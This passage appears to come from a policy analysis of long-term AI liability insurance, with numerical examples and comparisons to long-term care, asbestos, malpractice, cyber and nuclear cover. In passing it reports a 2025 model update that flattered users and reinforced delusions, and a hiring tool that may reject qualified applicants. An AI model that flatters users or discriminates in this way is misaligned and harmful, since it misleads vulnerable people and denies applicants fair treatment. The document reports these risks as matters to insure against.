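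If a new insurer accepts the firm's old retroactive date, it takes on those claims and charges $30,000 a year. If it insists on a new date, the firm needs an extension from its old insurer, which at a fair price would cost $90,000. The new insurer would then have no claims to pay for three years, so competition should push its premiums for those years close to zero. It would need to charge $30,000 in each of the next two years, so the firm pays $150,000 over five years either way.

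The retroactive date therefore ties a firm to its insurer only when rivals refuse to honor the old date and the current insurer overcharges for the extension or won't sell one. This can happen, especially after a bad year for the whole market, but the firm is still much less tied to its insurer than an 80-year-old long-term care policyholder whom no other insurer would accept.

### Use that grows after the sale

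A long-term care policy limits how much the risk can grow. The daily maximum caps what the insurer pays, and few people would choose to become disabled because they have insurance. But a business can use its AI system far more after buying the policy, or let it do riskier things. For example, a chatbot that answers questions in January may be approving refunds by June.

Trout and colleagues report two indexes compiled by AIUC. From 2023 to 2025, use of the most advanced AI systems grew by roughly 350 percent a year, while recorded incidents grew by roughly 100 percent a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 percent in two years (2² ÷ 4.5² ≈ 0.20).

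An insurer that charges each firm a fixed premium doesn't benefit from that improvement, because its claims costs depend on the number of incidents. Suppose a firm's expected claims double every year, as recorded incidents did, and the insurer fixes the annual premium for five years based on the first year's risk. Claims over the five years total 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 times the first year's, but the premiums cover only five times the first year's, less than a sixth of what the insurer needs.

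The indexes include new users, so claims at one established firm would probably grow more slowly than the indexes. The indexes also combine very different kinds of incident, and Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. But they add that a company's AI use typically jumps when it moves from a pilot to full production, which could easily happen during a contract.

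Long-term care insurers faced a milder version of this problem when assisted living became popular and policyholders claimed for a kind of care that the original data barely covered. That change took years, and no single policyholder could raise the cost twentyfold by choosing to use more care.

### One fault, many claims

Long-term care costs gradually diverged from insurers' forecasts. The losses were huge, but they built up over decades, so an attentive insurer could respond while most of its customers were still paying premiums. An AI insurer could lose as much from one fault in one model, with much less time to respond.

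According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable and reversed the change a week later because the model was flattering users and sometimes reinforcing their delusions. Every product that used the updated model could have had the same problem at the same time. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers cannot afford a provider's mistake "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

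If claims at the 200 firms are independent and the true rate is 3 percent, the insurer expects six a year and will see more than 14 only about once in 900 years. Suppose instead that all 200 firms use one model, and that claims arise only from a fault in it that has a 3 percent chance of occurring each year and produces a claim at every firm. The insurer still averages six claims a year, but it has none in 97 years out of 100 and 200 claims, costing $200 million, in each of the other three. Even at the correct premium of $30,000 per firm, the insurer would need 33 years of premiums to pay for one such event.

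A real fault would rarely harm every customer. Providers offer several models that fail in different ways, and Trout and colleagues write that most developers keep a backup from another company. Developers have also fixed known weaknesses quickly, before any caused a catastrophic loss. But a fault that harmed only a fifth of the 200 firms would still cost $40 million.

A right to raise premiums helps an AI liability insurer very little. When a long-term care insurer discovers that people are living longer, it has reason to expect higher claims, and a higher premium can pay for them. After a model fault, the provider repairs the model, and the insured firms may be no riskier than before. The fair premium is still $30,000, and anything above that is a charge for past losses, which a rival insurer can undercut.

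The insurer may recover little from the provider either. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and that other providers have similar terms. The main exception, according to CSIS, is for intellectual property claims. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers losses accumulating across many insurers' customers, and argue that customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case. For now, insurers protect themselves mainly by keeping limits low and excluding large failures at AI providers.

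### Costs that turn out lower

Almost every important assumption behind the old long-term care policies was too optimistic, but insurers can also be too pessimistic about a new risk. In December 2009 AM Best raised its estimate of US insurers' asbestos losses by $10 billion and cut its estimate of their pollution losses by $14 billion, to $42 billion, according to Altonji (2010).

Safety can also improve. Trout and colleagues describe how American anesthesiologists and their insurers began studying malpractice claims together after premiums rose in the 1970s. Anesthesia deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and premiums fell too. Studying claims was probably only one of several causes. AI systems could improve faster, since a developer can update every copy of a model at once.

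When an insurer guarantees a price for many years, its gains from good surprises don't match its losses from bad ones. Suppose the insurer of the 200 firms thinks claim rates of 1 and 3 percent are equally likely. It charges $20,000 a year, the right price for a 2 percent rate, and guarantees that price for ten years. The true rate becomes clear after five years.

If the rate is 3 percent, the insurer has lost $10 million, and it loses another $10 million over the next five years because every firm keeps its underpriced policy. If the rate is 1 percent, the insurer has gained $10 million, but the firms then leave for rivals that charge $10,000. The insurer loses $5 million on average, even though its original estimate was correct on average.

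If the insurer may charge $30,000 from the sixth year, its loss in the bad case is limited to $10 million and it breaks even on average. The right to reprice future cover is therefore valuable even when the insurer cannot recover past losses. In long-term care, policyholders who leave forfeit their fund, so an insurer that has charged too much is less likely to lose them.

### Asbestos and the policies already sold

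Long-term care insurance is the closest precedent for cover whose price an insurer sets many years ahead. Most AI cover is not priced that far ahead, and other kinds of liability insurance show more directly what can go wrong with it.

Asbestos is the best precedent for silent AI cover in occurrence policies that have already expired. Industry used asbestos widely in the 1960s and 1970s, and cancer can take up to 40 years to develop after exposure, according to Out-Law News. When workers sued, their claims fell under policies whose premiums insurers had collected decades before. The insurers couldn't raise those premiums or cancel the cover. *Reserving for Asbestos Liabilities*, a guide for actuaries, notes that a company may have no record of the policies.

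AM Best was still raising its estimate of the industry's eventual asbestos losses, after reinsurance, more than two decades after insurers began paying them. It raised the estimate from $65 billion to $75 billion in December 2009. The estimate rose again to $85 billion in 2012, according to Claims Journal's *A.M. Best Raises U.S. Asbestos Losses Estimate to $85B* (2012). The latest figure, in AM Best's *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline*, is $100 billion. Insurers had paid only about $7.7 billion of this by 1990.

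Insurers were also slow to set money aside. In 1994 their payments and reserves covered 33 percent of the expected cost of asbestos and pollution claims, according to the consultancy KCIC. AM Best now puts the figure at 97 percent, but Intelligent Insurer reports that insurers recorded $1.5 billion of new asbestos losses in 2024, the most in five years.

If a court finds in 2032 that ordinary liability policies from 2025 cover a type of AI injury, insurers will have to pay the claims from capital, because the policies will have expired and many of the customers may have moved to other insurers. Asbestos is a better guide here than long-term care, where insurers could seek higher premiums from the remaining policyholders.

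The comparison is probably a poor guide to the size of the loss. Trout and colleagues argue that developers rebuild much of AI technology every few months, so hidden faults have less time to do damage than a toxic material does. This is convincing for software defects but less so for a hiring tool that has rejected qualified applicants unnoticed for years, because replacing the tool doesn't erase the claims. Still, insurers should be exposed for less time than they were with asbestos, since some began excluding AI within a few years of its widespread use.

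### Malpractice and the move to claims-made cover

Medical malpractice insurers also faced claims that arrived years after the harm, but they were still selling new policies and could change the contract. In April 1975 St. Paul Fire and Marine, the largest malpractice insurer in Rhode Island, announced that it would stop renewing doctors' policies on an occurrence basis and sell only claims-made cover. Doctors and patients sued, alleging that the state's three other malpractice insurers had then refused to take St. Paul's customers, according to the US Supreme Court's 1978 decision in the case.

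The 200-firm example shows why an insurer would want this change. Suppose again that each lawsuit arrives three years after the error. With occurrence cover, the insurer has underpriced five years of harm by the time it discovers its mistake, so its shortfall is $20 million. With claims-made cover, it has paid only for errors from the first two years, so its shortfall is $8 million. Claims from the other three years will fall under policies it has not yet priced.

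The remaining $12 million moves to the customers, who will pay the higher rate for claims arising from old errors. They can't avoid this by changing insurers, because a rival that accepts their retroactive date must charge for the same errors. Claims-made cover thus makes customers pay for part of the old misjudgment even if they are free to switch. The insurer does this by setting the price later, rather than by billing customers for losses it has already suffered.

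This is the best precedent for the most ordinary error in AI liability, in which insurers misjudge the rate of individual mistakes and learn of it from lawsuits a few years later. Testudo already sells its AI cover on claims-made terms. The Rhode Island case also gives reason to doubt that businesses can always find another insurer. If every insurer loses confidence at once, a customer may be unable to buy cover from anyone, whatever its contract says.

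The comparison has limits because a doctor can treat only so many patients a day, while a popular AI system can repeat one mistake thousands of times.

### Cyber insurance and the jump in prices

Ransomware losses forced cyber insurers to correct their prices much faster than long-term care insurers did. US cyber claims reached 72.5 percent of premiums in 2020, according to ProgramBusiness' *Insurers Raise Cyber Rates Significantly Amid Costly Losses* (2022). Bob Wice of the insurer Beazley told S&P Global that insurers began offering less cover in late 2020.

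US prices were 96 percent higher in the third quarter of 2021 and 130 percent higher in the fourth, according to Marsh's *Global commercial insurance rates continue to moderate* (2022). Guy Carpenter's *Global Commercial Insurance Pricing Up 11% In First Quarter 2022* (2022) reports a rise of 110 percent in the first quarter of 2022. Some British customers had increases of more than 300 percent, according to S&P Global (2022).

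NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) gives the totals for US-based insurers, from which the average premium follows:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums | $2.75 billion | $4.83 billion | $7.26 billion |
| Policies in force | 4.02 million | 3.75 million | 3.91 million |
| Average premium per policy | $685 | $1,288 | $1,856 |

The average premium rose 171 percent in two years. Some of that may reflect larger policies, but most of it probably reflects higher prices. Brighthouse and its predecessors needed five increases to raise the Maryland long-term care premium by 101 percent.

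Cyber insurers may have recovered some of their past losses. ITPro Today's *Cyber Insurance Premiums Surge by 50% as Ransomware Attacks Increase* reports that after the price increases, claims fell to 43 percent of premiums on standalone policies and 48 percent on cyber cover included in other policies. Those ratios suggest that insurers charged more than current claims required. They could charge more because their competitors had suffered the same losses and were also short of capital.

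So the rival in the 200-firm example might charge $40,000 instead of $30,000 if the whole market has just lost money, and the old insurer could recover $10,000 a year from each firm. But high profits attract new sellers. NAIC cites an estimate that cyber prices worldwide have fallen 22 percent from their mid-2022 peak. The market-wide shortage left cyber insurance customers with few alternatives for perhaps two years, while long-term care customers have had few for decades.

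Cyber insurance is a better precedent than long-term care insurance for a sudden rise in claims across the market. CSIS argues that it is a poor precedent for a fault in a widely used AI model, because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others that run the same software. But CSIS also says conventional software can fail in the same way as a shared AI model, citing the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty security update disrupted companies around the world. The difference between cyber and AI risk therefore seems to be one of degree.

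The correction may be slower for AI liability. A company knows within days that ransomware has locked its computers, so insurers saw those losses almost immediately. Most claims under AI liability cover will come from third parties, who may take years to sue and settle. Cyber insurance is moving in this direction too, as Insurance Journal reports that third-party claims are rising by 30 percent and usually take longer to develop.

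## Contract terms for AI cover that runs for many years

An insurer that sells a business ten years of AI liability cover should specify in the contract what happens if its estimate of claims proves wrong. Long-term care contracts specified little more than that premiums could rise. Decades later, when most policyholders could no longer get cover elsewhere, insurers and regulators argued over how large the increases should be and how quickly they should take effect.

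The earlier example of 200 firms can be used to work out what each contract term would cost. The insurer expects 1 percent of the firms to have a $1 million claim each year, so it charges each firm $10,000. But the true rate is 3 percent, and the right premium is $30,000.

### Length of term and trigger

A short policy term limits the insurer's loss from a bad estimate. The insurer of the 200 firms loses $4 million for each year it cannot change its premium, so it would lose $12 million over a three-year term and $40 million over a ten-year term. Long-term care insurers promised cover for life, although they could not test their claim assumptions for about 20 years. When a three-year term ends, the customer risks a higher price or no offer at all, which is awkward for a software company with a ten-year contract to supply a hospital.

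The insurer can also make separate promises about renewal and price, for example by guaranteeing renewal for ten years but fixing the price for only one year at a time.

What triggers cover matters as much as how long the contract runs. A ten-year occurrence policy covers errors made during its term, so the insurer could be liable for a lawsuit in the fifteenth year over an error in the tenth, long after the last premium. Claims-made cover suits a long contract better because the insurer can reprice the risk from past errors before anyone sues over them. Its main weakness for the buyer is that the insurer can decline to renew just before the lawsuits arrive. Guaranteed renewal with the original retroactive date would fix that, but the insurer would then have to keep customers it has come to regard as dangerous.

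### A repricing formula stated at sale

Long-term care contracts did not state how to calculate an increase, and state regulators agreed on a common method only in December 2025. An AI insurer could put the formula in the contract:

next year's premium = expected claims per unit of use × units of use ÷ target loss ratio.

A unit of use might be 1,000 customer conversations or one approved payment. If a firm's chatbot handled ten times as many conversations after the policy was sold, the firm would automatically pay more. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with AI model suppliers to track each policyholder's use.

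This formula counts only future claims, so the insurer bears past losses. Texas tried to do much the same for long-term care, out of fairness to the remaining policyholders. AI insurers also have a commercial reason to do so, because a rival could undercut any surcharge for old losses. The buyer bears the risk that future claims will cost more, but knows from the start how the insurer will calculate the price. The insurer could attach a worked example showing that if claims triple, the premium triples. Minnesota's regulators found no such warning in the long-term care sales they reviewed.

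The difficulty is choosing who supplies the estimate of claims. An insurer that uses its own estimate of unreported claims can justify almost any increase. A public index of AI incidents would be harder to manipulate, but it might rise because of deepfake fraud elsewhere while the 200 firms were becoming safer. The formula will also become outdated. A price per conversation may make little sense for the systems that firms use in 2034, and a clause letting the insurer redefine the unit would restore much of the discretion the formula was meant to remove.

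### Early increases on partly credible data

Some long-term care insurers waited until the 2010s to admit that too few policyholders were lapsing. A contract can require the insurer to respond sooner by giving new claims data partial weight. Actuaries often set the weight as

weight on new data = n ÷ (n + k),

where n is the number of policy years observed so far, and k is higher the more the insurer trusts its original estimate. Suppose k is 600. After one year with 200 firms, the new data get a weight of 200 ÷ 800, or 25 percent. If 3 percent of the firms had claims, the estimate rises from 1 percent to 1.5 percent and the premium to $15,000. If claims continue at that rate, the premium changes as follows:

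| Year | Weight on claims so far | Premium | Insurer's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | $10,000 | $4.0 million |
| 2 | 25% | $15,000 | $3.0 million |
| 3 | 40% | $18,000 | $2.4 million |
| 4 | 50% | $20,000 | $2.0 million |
| 5 | 57% | $21,400 | $1.7 million |

The shortfall over five years is about $13 million, compared with $20 million if the insurer keeps its premium at $10,000. Policyholders pay for more of the pricing error, and sooner, but through smaller increases.

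They may also pay more because of bad luck. If the true rate is 1 percent, there is about a one in seven chance of four or more claims in the first year. Four claims would raise the premium to $12,500, even though the true rate doesn't justify the increase. Later data would bring the premium back down if the formula allows decreases as well as increases.

Lawsuits filed late are a bigger problem. If people sue three years after the error, the insurer sees no claims in the first year, and the formula would cut the premium to $7,500. The insurer therefore needs earlier evidence. Trout and colleagues recommend regular tests of the AI system and a detailed technical report as a condition of settling any major claim.

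### Caps on increases

A cap on how fast the premium can rise lets the buyer plan and gives the insurer a reason not to set the first premium too low. The cap offers little protection without a promise to renew, because an insurer that could not charge enough would let the policy end.

Suppose the insurer of the 200 firms discovers its error and starts raising the premium toward $30,000. No firm leaves, and the example ignores interest. The shortfall here starts with the first increase, so it comes on top of whatever the insurer lost before noticing:

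| Yearly cap | Increases needed to triple the premium | Shortfall on the way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | None |
| 50% | 3 | $4.5 million |
| 25% | 5 | $9.6 million |
| 15% | 8 | $16.5 million |
| 10% | 12 | $25.2 million |

The 10 percent cap limits the premium to $11,000 after the first increase and about $28,500 after the eleventh. Over those 11 years, the insurer loses more than half of what it would have lost if it had promised never to raise the premium.

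The assumption that no firm leaves while the premium is below $30,000 is realistic, because no sensible rival would charge less than that. But the insurer cannot later charge more than $30,000 to recover the $25.2 million, because the firms would then leave. It therefore bears the whole amount, or $126,000 per firm.

Maryland's 15 percent cap on long-term care premium increases had a similar effect, but many of those insurers had already set their prices by the time it limited them. If the cap is in the contract from the start, the insurer can charge for it or hold capital against it. A tight cap will cost most when the original estimate is most uncertain, which is also when buyers have most reason to want one.

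### Total limits and end dates for late claims

Unlimited benefit periods made long-term care insurers' mistakes much more expensive. AI liability policies already have fairly low limits. According to CSIS, specialist insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total.

In a long contract, the insurer must also decide whether the limit renews each year. A $5 million limit that renews could cost the insurer $50 million over ten years. If the $5 million instead covers all ten years, a firm with a $4 million claim in the second year has $1 million left for the next eight.

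Neither kind of limit protects the insurer enough if one faulty model harms all 200 firms. The insurer could also limit the total it pays all policyholders for a single event. With an event limit of $40 million and 200 claims of $1 million, each firm would receive $200,000 and bear the other $800,000. The value of each firm's policy would depend on how many other firms the fault had harmed.

Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses that start with a failure at a model provider. This exclusion is hard to apply because it requires finding out whether the provider or the customer caused an error. An investigator might have to run the same request on the provider's unmodified model, then check the customer's data and instructions. Trout and colleagues consider the exclusion effectively unenforceable without detailed records.

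The contract might set an end date for claims, covering only those made within five years after it ends. The insurer could then release the capital it had set aside. Such a clause would have spared insurers much of the cost of asbestos, but employers and sick workers would have borne it instead. If job applicants discovered six years after an AI contract ended that a hiring tool had discriminated against them, the insured firm would have to pay them itself.

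### Premiums adjusted after losses

When an ordinary insurer raises premiums to recover past losses, the customers who remain pay, whereas a retrospective premium is charged to those who held the cover when the loss happened.

Each of the 200 firms might pay $10,000 at the start of the year and agree to pay up to $20,000 more if the group's claims exceed its premiums. At the true claim rate, the insurer bills each firm the full $20,000 and collects the missing $4 million. A firm that has since moved to a rival insurer still owes its share, which avoids the shrinking-block problem.

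The policyholders pay for the error up to the agreed maximum, and the insurer pays anything above it. But the insurer may struggle to collect the extra premiums. If a tenth of the firms have closed by the time the bills arrive, it loses $400,000 for each year of cover. It could demand a deposit, but a young company may not be able to spare the money. Retrospective premiums also fail if one fault causes a $1 million claim at every firm. The extra $20,000 from each firm would raise only $4 million toward a $200 million loss. If the maximum were high enough to cover the whole loss, each firm would be paying for its own claim.

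### How US reactor operators share the cost of an accident

American nuclear power has used this arrangement for decades. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators owe a capped extra premium if an accident at any plant exhausts that plant's own insurance. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators’ Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) gives the current amounts:

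| Source of money | Who pays | Maximum per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability insurance | The insurer of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Operators of all 94 large reactors, up to $158.026 million per reactor | About $14.85 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5% | The same operators | $742.7 million |

The total is about $16.1 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives $16.3 billion because it counts 95 reactors. The extra one is a closed unit at San Onofre in California that still takes part in the pool, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

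An operator pays no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so it would take more than six years to pay the full amount. The annual cap protects operators from a sudden bill but could delay payments to victims.

The ordinary insurance premium for a site with one reactor averages about $1.1 million a year, so the extra premium could be more than 140 times as large. Regulators would be unlikely to allow such an increase on a long-term care policy. But a reactor operator knows in advance what would trigger the payment, the most it could owe and how quickly it would have to pay. Operators are also companies with large assets, and they cannot avoid the obligation by switching insurers, because it comes with the license to run a reactor.

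No large accident has tested the arrangement. The most expensive accident it has covered so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payments of about $71 million, well within the first layer of insurance. The Congressional Research Service cites damage to the public of more than $90 billion from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors. Liability for a similar accident in the United States would be limited to $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether to provide more.

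Critics call that limit a subsidy, because the industry doesn't pay for the worst accidents. Trout and colleagues reply that the system has earned the government a modest profit. That profit is weak evidence about the guarantee, because nobody has yet had to claim on it, and long-term care policies also brought in more than they cost for years.

The arrangement would be harder to copy for AI, because only a few companies build the most capable models. Suppose five of them shared a $20 billion pool equally. Each could owe $4 billion after a disaster, and if the company that caused it went bankrupt, the other four would owe $5 billion each. They might have to pay just as investors and customers were losing confidence in all of them.

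### Extra capital, reinsurance and catastrophe bonds

An insurer can keep its price steady by holding enough capital to survive underestimating claims. The insurer of the 200 firms would need an extra $20 million to get through five years at the true claim rate. If investors want a return 10 percentage points a year above what the capital earns in safe bonds, it costs $2 million a year, or $10,000 per firm, which doubles the original premium.

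If an insurer underprices the cover, its shareholders bear the losses first, but customers pay for that protection in advance through their premiums. The long-term care record suggests the protection is worth something, because General Electric could cover its losses with money from other businesses, which Penn Treaty lacked.

Reinsurance moved the cost of other companies' forecasting errors to General Electric but did not reduce the errors. Liability reinsurance contracts also usually come up for renewal every year. An insurer that promises ten years of AI cover could lose its reinsurance after the third year and still owe its customers seven more years of cover.

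A catastrophe bond avoids that mismatch for as long as the bond lasts. Investors put the full amount into a trust, so the insurer doesn't have to worry that they will be unable to pay. In return, they receive a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer uses the money to pay claims, and otherwise the investors get it back. But setting aside every dollar in advance is expensive, and Trout and colleagues estimate that such bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover.

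Some economists hope the price of these bonds would show how dangerous investors think AI is. Trout and colleagues are doubtful, because AI developers know far more about the risk than investors do. The bonds would also need a precise definition of an AI disaster, and a bond that pays out when a measured event occurs may pay more or less than the insurer owes.

### A paid-up benefit for firms that leave

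Long-term care insurers set low early premiums partly because they expected many customers to drop their policies and forfeit what they had paid. A paid-up benefit lets customers who leave keep some cover based on the premiums they have paid, so the price depends less on how many leave.

This matters for AI cover only if early premiums build a fund. Suppose an insurer that knows the true 3 percent rate sells a firm a five-year claims-made policy for new errors, and lawsuits arrive three years after the error. The expected cost is $30,000 in each of the last two years, or $60,000 over the policy, so a level premium would be $12,000 a year. A firm that leaves after three years has paid $36,000 and can still be sued over three years of errors.

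Full cover for those late claims would cost $90,000. The firm's $36,000 would pay for 40 percent of that, so the insurer could promise to pay $400,000 of each $1 million claim. The firm would keep some protection, and the insurer would not profit from the firm's departure.

The drawback is a higher starting price. In the earlier long-term care example, the insurer charged $784 a year because it expected 5 percent of holders to lapse annually. If it returned the whole fund to everyone who left, it would need $1,539 a year whatever the lapse rate, so it would avoid the forecasting mistake that cost long-term care insurers so much. But few buyers would choose that policy over a competitor's at $784, unless they understood why the cheaper policy was cheap or regulators required the benefit. An insurer that charges each year for that year's expected claims avoids the problem more simply, because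 it has no fund for anyone to forfeit.

### A mutual insurer for AI developers

Contract terms can divide a loss differently, but they do not make a very large loss easier to insure. Leung and colleagues list six conditions for insurability: losses happen by chance, they are largely independent of each other, insurers can estimate them, the largest possible loss is limited, the premium is affordable, and policyholders do not cause losses deliberately. They suggest asking which obstacles to meeting these conditions each proposed institution would remove.

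Trout also asks whether insurance would make disasters less likely. Insured companies may take less care, a problem called moral hazard. But insurers can counter it by monitoring customers, making them pay part of each loss, charging careless ones more, or refusing to cover those who are careless. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers, because market pressure is weak there and the company may be unable to pay for all the harm it could cause.

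Guaranteed renewable cover would take away some of an insurer's tools for limiting risk, including the right to drop a careless customer. This does little harm when the risk is dementia, which nobody chooses. But an AI developer can choose to release a model after fewer safety tests, so a long contract would need conditions such as regular inspections, a large deductible and a right to suspend cover.

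Trout proposes a law that would require a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophic harm, preferably through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. A "pure captive", which one company owns to cover only itself, would not meet the requirement. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Trout, Kvist and Dattani argue that a mutual's members would enforce standards, review each other's incidents and pool safety research because their own money would be at stake. All three work for AIUC, which sells AI insurance. They have a working example in Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insures American nuclear plants against damage to their own sites.

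A mutual would avoid two of the problems in long-term care insurance. It would have no shareholders to fight with policyholders over who pays for a mistake, and as the sole insurer it would not need to underprice to win customers. But members could still agree on contributions that were too low, since each would rather spend the money on building AI. And with only a few members, the mutual would do little to spread the largest losses.

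### A national incident database and licensed verifiers

Gregory Allen's CSIS report makes four recommendations. The first is an AI incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Companies could report ordinary incidents anonymously and with some legal protection, as pilots have done since 1976 through a NASA-run system. Congress would require reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure.

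A shared database of AI incidents is the cheapest proposal and probably the most useful, because no single insurer has enough claims to estimate how often AI systems cause harm. But shared data can still miss important changes, as the public surveys used by long-term care insurers missed the growth of assisted living. An AI database would need to record how much each kind of system is used and what each incident cost, and underwriters would have to give older reports less weight as the technology changed.

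Allen also wants the NAIC to bring state and federal officials together before AI exclusions become standard. The officials would recommend how broad an exclusion should be, identify which risks businesses can no longer insure, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London imposed a similar requirement for cyber risks from 2020. Ending silent cover, where a policy covers AI only because it doesn't exclude it, would help sellers of long-term AI policies, who now compete with cover that costs nothing extra. The NAIC may be slow to act, however, since its members took nine years to choose a formula for long-term care rate increases.

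Another recommendation is to license independent organizations to check AI systems against agreed standards. Connecticut plans to license up to five in a pilot program starting in July 2027, and courts will give their findings some weight in lawsuits. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks chose the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen answers that the state would license the verifiers and that their staff could not own shares in the companies they check. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, paid for Allen's report.

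The long-term care rules of 2000 required actuaries to certify initial premiums, but researchers found no clear overall change in those premiums afterward. Certification alone may therefore not be enough for AI cover. Verifiers might be more effective if insurers also risked their own money on the results.

### A government backstop

Finally, Allen recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses but delay putting it into effect until better data are available. AI companies and their insurers would pay first, then the industry as a whole, and the government would pay only for losses above that. Allen cites a sketch of these layers in the blueprint by Trout and colleagues, which has roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

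Both reports recommend this model over the federal terrorism insurance program created after the September 11 attacks. Trout and colleagues describe that program as a straight subsidy that may encourage carelessness. Under both proposals, the government could also ask for something in return for its guarantee, such as security measures or a share of the premiums.

Congress would have to define an AI catastrophe before one happened. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a loss of about $1.4 billion. They did not settle until January 2024.

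An AI developer that expects public money after a disaster has less reason to prevent one. Allen overlooks this in arguing that if AI proves easy to insure, a government backstop would never be used and so would cost nothing. Trout and colleagues point out that the government would probably step in anyway, so agreeing on a backstop beforehand could at least make the industry pay for some of that protection in advance. There was no such agreement when the long-term care insurer Penn Treaty failed, and health insurers had to pay much of the bill.

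The federal government could start by having insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as Carpenter (2026) proposes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. It already requires this for terrorist attacks. The insurers' estimates would probably vary widely, but the variation would help anyone deciding how much capital to hold against a ten-year policy. A written estimate would also make it harder for an insurer to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the loss.

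### The case for waiting

An insurer could also decline to sell long-term AI cover for now. The federal employees' long-term care program has not accepted new applications since 2022.

Legal uncertainty is one reason for insurers to wait before fixing long-term terms. Eastland (2026) writes in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration wants to use legal liability to enforce AI safety, but that this sets up future conflicts over who will pay. If an insurer fixes its terms today, a court or legislature could later move the liability onto its customers. The technology is equally hard to predict. If the length of task that AI agents can complete kept doubling every four months, a ten-year contract would span 30 doublings. Nobody knows whether that pace will last, and the right premium could depend heavily on whether it does.

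Businesses also have less need for a long-term commitment from an insurer than elderly policyholders do, because a firm can usually find another liability insurer. The insurer can sell one-year policies in the meantime and learn from the claims.

Trout and colleagues call the instinct to wait "understandable but mistaken", partly because insurers who wait for claims history will get data on AI systems that are no longer in use. They estimate that the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, with only $56 billion of that from lost lives and property. Insurers then excluded terrorism, which halted construction projects and grounded airlines that could not operate without cover. Insurers could similarly withdraw cover after a major AI disaster.

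These are good reasons to start pricing AI risk now, but an insurer can do that with annual policies. The stronger argument for long-term cover is that annual policies would let every insurer leave after a disaster, and guaranteed renewal would prevent that. The guarantee helps only if the insurer survives, so the insurer would have to set modest coverage limits and hold plenty of capital.

An insurer could find out what the guarantee is worth by selling it separately. A firm with an annual policy might pay a yearly fee for the right to renew $1 million of cover for five years at a price set by a formula. If few firms paid the fee, the insurer would learn at little cost that most were content with annual cover.
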